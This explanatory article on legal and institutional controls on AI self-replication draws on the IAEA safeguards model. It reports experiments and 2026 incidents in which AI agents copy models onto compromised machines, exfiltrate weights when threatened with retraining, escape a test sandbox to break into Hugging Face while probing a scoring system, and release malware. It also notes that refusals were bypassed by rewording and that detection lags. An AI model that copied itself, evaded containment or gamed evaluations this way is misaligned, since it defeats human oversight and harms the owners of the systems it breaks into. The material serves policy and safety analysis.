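# Legal and institutional controls on AI self-replication, and the IAEA safeguards model

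## Model weights, copies and why governments might control them

An advanced artificial intelligence (AI) model is stored as a large computer file, and whoever holds the file can copy it. In some circumstances the model can copy itself. Governments can use rules, declarations, inspections and penalties to limit who may copy the most capable models and where the copies may go. Some of these controls are law, but many are only proposals. Writers on the subject often draw on the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors have spent decades checking that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

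The file contains the model's weights. An AI model is a neural network, made of simple computing units connected in layers, and each weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection. During training, a developer's computers run enormous amounts of text, images and other data through the network and adjust the weights to reduce its errors. The finished weights capture "what the model has learned", in the words of *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the public release of advanced models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing, and most of the policy problem comes from this difference in cost.

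### Storing a model and running one

The size of the file is the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 122 billion weights. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group Palisade, gives its size as about 119 gigabytes, or roughly one byte per weight, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are larger. The US research organisation RAND (2024), in a report on protecting weights from theft, put them in the range of terabytes (thousands of gigabytes). Two terabytes still fit on a portable drive. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, 119 gigabytes take about sixteen minutes to send and two terabytes about four and a half hours. RAND said the large size helps defenders because it makes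 copying easier to notice. A model's architecture, the plan of how its units connect, is so much smaller that an engineer could memorise it.

A stored file does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable machines. An instance is one running copy, and it needs specialised chips with enough memory to hold the weights, software to run the calculations, and electricity. To act as well as answer, the model also needs a harness, a program through which it can issue commands and use tools. Air and colleagues ran the Qwen model on two of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cloud companies rent out at $5–8 an hour for the pair. Two smaller models ran on a single older chip for $1–2 an hour. Two H100s at full load draw about 1.4 kilowatts, no more than an electric heater. The most capable models may need far more hardware and specialised facilities, so for them the chips are a bigger obstacle than the file.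 A copy needs a network connection to arrive, to serve distant users and to spread further, but it can run without one once the transfer is complete.

An order to remove a model has to cover both its stored files and its running instances. Anyone with the right chips can start new instances from any files that remain, and any instances still running hold the weights in the chips' memory until someone stops them.

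### How copies come about

Most copies of a model's weights are routine, because a popular model answers requests on many machines at once and every group of chips that serves users holds the weights. *CloakLM* (2026), a study of how to disguise weights in chip memory, says that developers tend to train models on purpose-built clusters under close control, whereas serving spreads one unchanging file over rented chips, shared data centres and distant sites. A commercial model therefore exists in many copies, some of them on other companies' machines, even if no one has stolen or released it.

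Backups increase the number of copies of a model's weights. A backup is a stored copy that nobody intends to run unless the working copy fails. During training, developers save the weights at intervals so that they do not lose weeks of work in a crash, and afterwards they keep duplicates on separate storage. Large storage systems also duplicate files automatically in case a disk fails, so an organisation may hold copies that none of its staff decided to make.

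A developer may also license a model to a partner, such as a cloud company that hosts it for its own customers or a bank that wants it on its own premises. The developer then depends on the partner's security and on a contract. By 2024 RAND knew of at least one leading model, and arguably a second, that had leaked and could not be recovered. It cites the leaks of a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both leaks involved copies the developer had handed over. Meta had given its weights to approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive traced the leak there to an employee of an early customer.

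The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes increasing levels of access to models, from those no outsider can use, through those customers reach over a website or programming interface, to open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Only open-weight release is irreversible. A hosting site can remove the file, which stops casual users, but nobody can recall the copies already on other people's computers.

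Outside hackers, employees or a state's intelligence service may steal model weights. Distillation, a practice on the border of theft, means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. In September 2026, US security agencies said that six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to leading American models (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Distillation transfers abilities without copying the weights, so a rule about copying weights would not cover it.

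In self-replication, an AI system makes a working copy of itself on another computer without a person carrying out the steps. It has to gain access to a machine with suitable chips, move the weights and the harness there, and start the software. Air and colleagues showed the whole sequence with open-weight models against deliberately weak targets. They distinguish between a person launching a self-copying agent on purpose, as criminals already do with computer worms, and an agent copying itself on its own initiative. In the second case, a closed model must first get at its own weights and remove them from their authorised place, which is called exfiltration. An open-weight model can skip that step, and in some of the experiments the agents downloaded the public file instead.

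### The case for control

The most distinctive worry is a system that nobody can switch off. An operator can stop an agent that runs in one data centre, but once the agent has spread, somebody has to find and disable every copy. Air and colleagues write that there is then "no single off switch". How likely this is remains disputed. Air and colleagues concede that the main limits on such spread outside the laboratory are probably the scarcity of internet-facing servers with the right chips and the difficulty of finding ones that an agent can break into.

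Whether open release makes the danger worse is also contested. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release aggravates it, though they say they will add it if evidence appears. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself releases open-weight models. They also note that a developer cannot push a correction to downloaded copies and must hope that users adopt it. This is in tension with the omission, because the developer would face that same problem if a released model later proved hard to control.

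Misuse is an older and better-documented reason for government control. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight Meta model for under $200 of computing. For the largest models, Tse and colleagues expect the danger to come mainly from well-resourced actors, since others could not afford to run or retrain them. Cost would do little to stop a hostile state. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an adversary who stole weights could wipe out years of a country's technological lead. Part of this argument is commercial, and a developer's loss of trade secrets is not in itself a public danger. RAND separated the two motives, treating intellectual property as the long-standing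 one and national security as the newer one. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic raised both loss of control and the risk of systems falling into the wrong hands at the United Nations, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

Copying model weights also makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for misuse. A company that serves a model from its own machines can watch for abuse, close accounts and keep records for investigators. Tse and colleagues observe that once others hold the weights, the developer can't see how people use the model or trace a particular misuse to its source. A court or regulator looking for someone responsible may find a series of anonymous people who modified the model.

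### The case for leaving copies alone

Much copying of model weights is good engineering. A hospital or power company that relies on a model needs it to survive a fire in one building, and a strict limit on copies would make the service more fragile. Copies also preserve old models. Researchers cannot check an old finding about a model that no longer exists, and in November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists.

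There are also wider arguments for releasing model weights openly. Some research into how models work internally requires the weights, because a programming interface gives access only to inputs and outputs. Outsiders with the weights can also test a developer's claims. Tse and colleagues add that open copies lower the barriers to competition, let people in poorer regions adapt models to languages that large companies neglect, and allow an organisation to process sensitive data without sending it to anyone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) credits open weights with distributing power and reducing single points of failure. It also notes that open models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months. If so, tightly controlling the copies of one frontier model only delays the spread of its abilities, unless the rules also cover the open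 models that follow.

In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration considered such arguments and concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, though it advised the government to build the capacity to monitor them and act later. Companies' positions roughly follow their business models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* places Anthropic and OpenAI on the side of closed frontier models, and Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face, a site that hosts models for download, on the side of openness. OpenAI also released open-weight models in 2025, so the division is not strict.

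### Copying and self-improvement

Political statements of 2026 mostly concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work of building more capable AI, rather than copying. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, urged limits on it in September. Brakel took up that demand for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), as did a group of civil society organisations in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). In the United States, Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes other bills, in the US and Britain, aimed at superintelligent AI. Neither Brakel's statement nor the civil society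 statement mentions copying.

Self-replication produces more copies of the same model, while self-improvement produces a better model with new weights. A company could break a limit on self-improvement inside its own data centre without making one unauthorised copy, and a mediocre model could spread across a hundred servers without getting any better. An inspector looking for copying would search for large file transfers and unexplained running instances, whereas one looking for self-improvement would examine training runs and who, or what, designs them. The two can reinforce each other, since more instances can do more research, but a ban on one would not cover the other. European lawmakers kept them distinct in *Recital 110*, part of the explanatory preamble to the EU's AI Act, which lists the risk of models "making copies of themselves" alongside that of models training other models.

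### The nuclear comparison and the parts of a control regime

States founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to check that it stays peaceful. The agency is based in Vienna and has about 180 member states. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept the agency's safeguards. They declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the declarations against measurements. The IAEA comes up in debates about AI because it is the best-known case of governments admitting international inspectors to sites where a technology has both civilian and military uses. In September 2026, leaders and ministers of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland's office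 published. They asked UN members to explore an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states", but did not name the IAEA as its template. The comparison is weaker for model weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place, whereas removing plutonium leaves a shortfall that a careful count can reveal.

Any regime for AI copies would still need much the same parts. It starts with a rule that defines forbidden copying and exempts the routine copies every AI service depends on. Legal duties then apply that rule to people and companies able to obey it, and transfer limits cover licences, exports and open release. An inventory records where the authorised copies and backups are and which ones their holders have deleted. Inspectors need a way to check the inventory against what is in the data centres, and *AI Security Priorities* suggests that hardware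 which keeps weights in locked custody could supply part of the proof. Enforcement has to deal with both the violator and the unauthorised copy, which keeps working after the violator has been fined. Since a copy can cross a border in minutes, states would also need an international agency, or a substitute for one, to check each other's compliance.

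## What tests and incidents show about AI systems copying themselves

By late 2026, several research groups had watched AI systems copy themselves from one computer to another in closed test networks, but nobody had publicly confirmed a case outside such a network. The most complete evidence comes from the Palisade study of May 2026. Its headline percentages are easy to misread without knowing how the study was designed.

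### The Palisade experiments

In most runs, Air and colleagues used two simulated computers on a private network. One held the agent, and the other ran a website with a single planted weakness and no defences. They prompted the agent to break in, find the login details and install a working copy of a model and its harness on the second machine, and no one intervened after that. They counted a run as a success only when the new copy answered a request. They ran more than 1,000 experiments across all variations, and the table gives the results for the basic task.

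| Model | Weights it copied | Attempts | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
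| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and cannot access their own weights, so the researchers gave them the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to install instead. The 81% result for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it can break into a machine and set up a different model there.

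GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in 33% of attempts when refusals are excluded, but in only about 15% of all attempts. Refusals offer little protection, though, because the researchers could often get round them by rewording the request. The samples are also small. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts, so its true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 22% to 47%.

The strongest models were better at breaking into a target than at getting a copy running on it. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in every attempt it did not refuse, but got a copy working in only 16% of them. Its successor, three months later, was no better at breaking in but completed the whole task five times as often. Most of the improvement was in moving large files and getting software to run, skills that developers want their models to have anyway. Both companies have since released stronger models,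 so the 2026 figures are best read as a lower bound.

The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with one prompt. It broke into the second machine, installed itself and passed on the prompt. Each new copy then did the same to the next machine, up to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was working when the researchers stopped the experiment. However, they had set up each machine to reach the next under a fixed name, so no copy had to search for a target. This was also a single successful demonstration. In the simulated networks, where the researchers measured success rates, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9% of attempts at the second step and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals.

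### Ability and inclination

All these agents copied a model because a person told them to. Air and colleagues distinguish capability (whether a system can replicate if it tries) from propensity (whether it seeks to), and they measured only capability.

Other experiments have tested propensity, most of them by putting a model under contrived pressure. In one, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35–80% of trials, against 0.5% in the comparison group. In another, more than half the models tested tried to replicate when they ran into operational trouble on a computing cluster. By the end of 2025, however, the UK government's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. The results suggest that some models will copy themselves in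 the right circumstances, but they don't show how often such circumstances arise in ordinary use. A criminal who deliberately launches a self-copying agent doesn't need a model with this propensity.

In 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, described the wider danger as "rogue replication", in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Besides copying themselves, rogue agents would have to keep finding computing power and survive people's attempts to remove them. Palisade's agents didn't have to search for machines, and nobody tried to stop them. A later METR report covered unreleased models inside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, it concluded that models now have the means, motive and opportunity to run small rogue deployments. Such a deployment could be an unauthorised instance on the company's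 own chips, with the model's weights never leaving the company.

Companies have meanwhile given replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024, and removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

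### Earlier tests

People still cite older results, although newer models have surpassed all of them. In March 2025 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could create a separate running copy of themselves, including some built on models with as few as 14 billion weights. The team gave each model ten trials and no detailed instructions. The agents already had access to the place they copied themselves to, so the experiment did not require a break-in, as Palisade's later one did.

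An earlier Fudan paper, from December 2024, announced that AI had crossed a "red line" and was sharply criticized on the forum LessWrong. The review *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line* called the task rather trivial, about thirty steps of the kind language models do well, and said there were too few trials. In another discussion there, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a critic objected that the models had in effect copied a working installation to another folder on the same computer. The critic added that packaging a model inside an ordinary virus would also count as self-replicating AI, so the ability alone makes a poor red line. This objection still applies to any rule that forbids replication regardless of how much the system does for itself.

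The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) tests the components of self-replication separately, with 201 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, replicating onto new computers and staying there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model of the time, did well in 15 of 20 task families when it had ten tries at each task. Models could navigate websites that rent out computing power, but they struggled to install themselves and keep their access. The institute cautioned that success on every component would not guarantee success at the whole sequence. Its later figures, which Air and colleagues quote, show success on its replication tests rising from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

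*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) introduced a scoring system and tested eight models on five small tasks each. The models passed 26 of the 40 model-task combinations. The easiest task was copying a program file within one folder, and the hardest copying task was sending such a file to a neighbouring simulated computer. The test machines had about one gigabyte of disk space by default, far too little for the weights of any of the models tested. The models reached level 2 on scales that run to 5, but no task went higher than level 2. The scores reward speed and thrift so heavily that a model that passed two tasks tied for first with one that passed all five. *SOCK* is much more useful for its vocabulary of levels than as evidence that a model can spread.

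### Worms and household devices

Two studies published after Palisade's tested spread on a larger scale and on cheaper machines. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm around an unmodified open-weight model that fits on a single chip. They released it fifteen times, for seven days each, into an isolated imitation of a company network with 33 machines. On average it copied itself to about 20 of them, or 62%, and in some runs it reached a seventh generation of copies. Individual attacks often failed, but the worm still spread because surviving copies kept returning to a difficult machine until one of them succeeded. A low success rate per attempt therefore does not by itself mean that a worm will fail to spread.

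Most machines in an ordinary office have no chip that could run such a model. When the worm took over one of these, it installed only the agent program, which sent its prompts to an infected machine that had such a chip. An inspector who searched only for copies of the weights would miss every machine that had only the agent program.

The Toronto-led team had planted at least one weakness on every machine and installed no active defences. It also did not design the worm to hide itself, partly to avoid helping criminals. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an outside assessment, concluded that the experiment is better evidence of adaptation than of covert operation. Dividing up a network, cancelling stolen logins, isolating infected machines and installing security updates still stop this kind of worm.

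In October 2026 two Anthropic researchers, Zhou and Freeman, reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) that GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and stronger models can complete the whole replication sequence in simplified tests. In five trials on an isolated network, GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines four times and seven of them once, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from a Chinese financial news site. As in Palisade's tests of Claude, GLM-5.2 installed a smaller model instead of itself; this one had eight billion weights. The researchers had also removed some security steps, according to the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026).

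Zhou and Freeman expect models of 30 billion weights or fewer to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Such models could run on smart ovens or cheap television boxes. The researchers linked fifteen $55 television boxes by hand and ran a 26-billion-weight model across them, which produced roughly one word every three seconds. Criminals have already assembled a network of two million hijacked boxes. The researchers calculated that a network of that size could run about 133,000 copies of the model at once. A replicator spread across it would be very hard to switch off, but for now the copies' combined output would only match that of about forty H100 chips.

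### What security experts dispute

Outside specialists largely accepted Palisade's result but questioned its importance. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at a consultancy, described the experiment as a series of fairly standard intrusion steps against systems full of bugs. Air and colleagues concede much of this, acknowledging that real websites usually have layers of protection that the test sites lacked, and rarely store the login details an intruder would need to take over the machine. They respond that hacking ability is advancing on its own, and that their contribution is to show the copying that follows a break-in.

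A model's size is a harder obstacle. Watkins considered replication infeasible for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos because of the resources it needs, and experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would look suspicious. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI, and that their agents moved the files in several different ways, so defenders have no single pattern to look for. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the median organisation takes ten days to notice an intruder. That gap also matters for legal reporting deadlines. Their argument is strongest for AI companies and cloud providers, whose normal traffic would hide a copy. It is much weaker for a hospital or a school, where a transfer of that size would stand out, though few machines there could run a large model anyway.

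The Guardian headlined a 2026 article *"No one has done this in the wild"*, and no confirmed case of an AI system copying itself in the wild had become public by early December 2026. That is some evidence against a fast-spreading AI worm, which would be hard to overlook, but weaker evidence against a single stolen copy running quietly on rented chips. Watkins thought the nearer danger was criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar attacks, and nothing in the Palisade results contradicts that.

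### The break-ins of 2026

AI agents broke into real companies in 2026, but in the best-documented case the published evidence does not show that they copied their weights. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to have no open connection to the internet. OpenAI's technical report describes how agents got around this restriction on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, using login details they had found online. California later sued OpenAI over the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test's automatic scoring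 worked.

OpenAI said the agents took credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories from Hugging Face. Model weights appear neither in that list nor in METR's main findings. The agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, where unreleased weights were more likely to be stored. METR's investigation did not cover this later breach, so it cannot establish whether the agents reached any weights. METR found that the attack on Hugging Face subsided after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. This suggests that the agents still depended on OpenAI's machines, because agents that had copied themselves elsewhere could have continued.

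The incident also shows how slowly people may react. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that staff traced it to agents using a message board but let the evaluation continue. OpenAI detected the activity that led it to discover the July break-in only on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended. At the pace of Palisade's chain, copies could go through well over a hundred successive generations in six days if they found enough machines.

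Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between July and September, in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed the potential for misbehaviour this severe. This is a problem for any rule that relies on developers to test whether a model is inclined to replicate.

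Some reports of "self-replicating" AI concern something other than a model copying itself. SecurityWeek describes an Anthropic experiment in which three Claude agents were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language. The agents came to treat one another as saboteurs and released self-replicating malware. The malware was ordinary code, and the report does not describe any agent copying its own weights. Anyone drafting a ban on self-replicating AI would have to decide whether it covers a model that releases such code.

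## How proposed bans define forbidden copying

The best-known proposals to forbid AI self-replication are each a sentence or two long, and none is law. Anyone applying one would need to know what counts as a copy, who can authorize one, whether the rule forbids copying or the ability to copy, and who is responsible for a breach. The proposals differ on all of these points and leave several open.

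### The main wordings

The earliest of these proposals, Principle 22 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), came out of a conference of AI researchers in California. It calls for strict control of self-replicating systems but doesn't ban them, and it applies only to systems designed to replicate. The principle probably wouldn't cover the models that copied themselves in the Palisade tests, which were general-purpose models that happened to be good enough at breaking into computers and moving files.

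Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed a much stricter rule to the US Senate in December 2023. Under the rule, set out in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), developers would have to prove before release that their systems would not replicate themselves or break into other computers. A system that did either would come off the market at once, and its provider might also pay a fine. Russell's later versions are less strict. In January 2025, he told journalists in Hong Kong that AI systems should not replicate "without permission" (China Daily, 2025). Two months later, in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), Russell and eight co-authors listed self-replication among possible red lines but stressed that they were not necessarily advocating any of them as law.

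Chinese and Western scientists agreed on the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing in March 2024. The statement has the most detailed wording on copying. Its signatories included Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. Senior Chinese officials who met the scientists were enthusiastic about the statement, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account published by the research group FAR.AI.

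The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, has far more prominent support, including 15 winners of Nobel Prizes or the Turing Award. It asks governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" but does not mention replication. The campaign's website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, gives a ban on self-replication as an example of a red line but states that the campaign does not endorse any specific one.

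| Text | Operative words | What it targets | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2017 | "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" | the design | any such system under strict controls |
| Russell, 2023 | proof of no "self-replication" | the act, with proof before release | no exception |
| IDAIS, 2024 | "able to copy or improve itself" | the ability | copying with "explicit human approval and assistance" |
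| World Economic Forum, 2025 | "must not autonomously create copies of themselves" | the act | copies that people make |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, example on its website | "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" | the ability | replication with "explicit human authorization" |

### Where the Global Call stands

The call demanded an agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026, but governments had not reached one by early December. The organisers' own plan was more modest. They hoped that states would endorse some first red lines at a summit in India in February and define them more fully at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. A General Assembly resolution or a group of willing states would then open the way to treaty negotiations by the end of the year, so a working agreement would have had to come later.

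Leaders were still making general appeals late in the year. On 24 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). That timetable would run well past the call's deadline. Guterres wanted common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Six days later British prime minister Andy Burnham urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The United States is the main obstacle. In September Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as quoted in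 Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

The Beijing scientists had put copying and self-improvement in the same sentence, but two and a half years later the organisers were pressing mainly for limits on self-improvement. In a September statement with AI Safety Connect, they asked governments to begin negotiating thresholds for recursive self-improvement and to create an authority able to verify them.

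### What counts as a copy

Of these texts, only the IDAIS statement explains what it means by copying. It covers exact copies and also "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". The second category matters because it is easy to avoid making an exact copy. Compressing a model by storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size and changes nearly every stored number, yet the model behaves much as before. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, also changes the numbers. An inspector who compared digital fingerprints, short codes computed from a file's contents, would find no match in either case.

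Descent is a better test of copying than similarity of abilities. Testing for similar abilities would require someone to set a threshold, and a thief could compress a model until it fell just below it. A rule based on descent could cover any file made from the protected weights, however much someone has altered it since. Company records would settle most cases. Where there are no records, fine-tuned weights usually stay close enough to the originals for a comparison to show where they came from.

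A descent test would not cover distillation, which means training a new model on an old one's answers. The IDAIS wording covers distillation if an AI system does the training and the new model is about as capable. But it also covers an AI system that helps to build an equally capable model from scratch, which is ordinary work at the leading companies. A rule that broad would govern AI research, not just copying, and would need different inspectors and evidence.

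The word "itself" leaves a larger gap, because a ban on systems copying themselves would not apply when an agent installs a different model. In the Palisade experiments, the Claude and GPT models installed a Qwen model on the machines they broke into, and in Anthropic's later tests, GLM-5.2 installed a much smaller model. The danger of an agent spreading from machine to machine is much the same in these cases. To cover them, the rule would have to forbid an agent from installing any capable model without permission.

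A rule that counted every new file would outlaw automatic backups, which are exact copies that storage software makes without the model's involvement and without a person approving each one. A more sensible rule would permit backups only on storage that the developer has declared. Exempting all stored files and regulating only running instances would let an agent send its weights to outside storage and leave someone else to start them.

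### Whose approval counts

A busy cloud service starts more instances of a model within seconds and shuts them down when demand falls. A separate program does this within limits set in advance by the company's engineers. None of the proposed bans would forbid it, because the model isn't copying itself. It is less clear whether they would forbid copying if the company puts an AI agent in charge of its computers and the agent decides to start more instances of its own model. The engineers have approved this in general but not on each occasion. The IDAIS wording also requires human "assistance", which, taken literally, means that someone has to take part every time, and no large service could work that way.

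Dropping "assistance" also creates a problem. Palisade's researchers told their agents to replicate and then left them alone, so the agents had human approval but no human help. A criminal who launches a self-copying agent approves of the copying too. The example on the Global Call's website would therefore permit the attack that worries security experts most, unless "human authorization" means authorisation from someone entitled to give it. Russell's group avoided this by forbidding the behaviour even when a person asks for it, but that rule would also put the agent that runs its company's computers in breach.

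A workable definition of approval would require permission from both whoever is responsible for the weights and whoever owns the machine they are being copied to. For a closed model, both would normally be the developer or its contractors. The developer of an open-weight model has already given everyone the first permission, so only the machine owner's is still needed. Breaking into a computer to install such a model is already illegal under hacking laws. The new rule would therefore matter mainly when an agent rents its machines, since the owner has then accepted a customer without knowing it is an AI agent.

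Agents that launch sub-agents make it harder to decide what the approval has to cover. The harness typically opens another session with a model that is already running, so no file moves and there may be no new instance. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that shared a message board in July could all have been sessions of this kind. Counting every sub-agent as a copy would outlaw many ordinary products, but exempting them all would allow an agent to start an unmonitored instance on its own company's chips. The approval should therefore state how many instances may run, on which machines and for what purpose.

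### Reproduction without copying a file

A model can also reproduce without its weights being copied. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) distinguishes five ways for a language model to reproduce. The two that don't copy weights are writing a program that trains a new model and teaching a new model from its own output. The other three are copying its weight file exactly, copying it with small random changes, and copying it and then fine-tuning the copy.

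In the program route, the parent model responds to a fixed phrase by writing out a short text, which Hintze calls its genome. In the simplest version this was 1,791 bytes long, about a page of prose. A closed test environment runs the text as a program, which builds a new network and trains it on the same text until the network can reproduce it. The environment then gives the new model the fixed phrase, and the cycle repeats. The environment blocked access to the parent's file, so only the genome passed from one generation to the next. Hintze followed one line for three generations and sampled twenty texts from each model. In each generation, 14 or 15 of the twenty had no errors, and the errors in the rest all broke the program.

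These models had about 1.2 million weights and could only output their own genome. Writing a genome that works takes a much stronger model. Hintze asked nine flagship models to write one, and five succeeded, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion weights. Anthropic's content filter blocked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, although the same model had already written the genomes for the main experiments as Hintze's coding assistant.

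Hintze also tried teaching with a small language model of 0.6 billion weights. The parent generated a large body of text, and the child, a new network with random weights, learned to match the parent's predictions. After two billion tokens (fragments of words), the child reproduced the genome almost perfectly, but on standard tests it had recovered only about a third of the parent's advantage over guessing. Training took about two days on an H200 chip, which would cost $100–200 to rent for that time. Hintze concluded that large models cannot yet reproduce this way at an acceptable cost.

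An inspector looking for weight files in transit would find none in either experiment, only a short program and a great deal of computing. The IDAIS wording would not clearly apply either, because a child with a third of its parent's advantage is hardly a system of similar ability. For now, a drafter can reasonably leave this kind of reproduction out of a rule on copying, because training a capable child would need so much computing that rules on large training runs could cover it. However, Hintze warns that someone could already breed very small models to exploit a particular security weakness, and those would fall below any computing threshold.

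The experiments also help show that "autonomously" has to mean that no person carries out the steps. If it meant without any help from the surroundings, no AI system would ever replicate autonomously. Hintze's models relied on the test environment to run their programs, much as a virus relies on its host's cells, and no organism reproduces entirely without outside help.

### Banning the act or banning the ability

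A ban on the act of self-replication leaves existing models legal and sets a fairly concrete test, which is whether a copy appeared somewhere without permission. But someone has to notice the copy, and by then it already exists. Hintze expects that the size of a large model would make its covert spread easy to detect. Palisade points out that normal traffic at AI companies would hide such a transfer, which makes easy detection doubtful where it matters most. Russell and the other contributors to the World Economic Forum article accept that penalties afterward may not be enough when the stakes are high. They would add licensing or certification before release, continuous monitoring and automatic shutdown.

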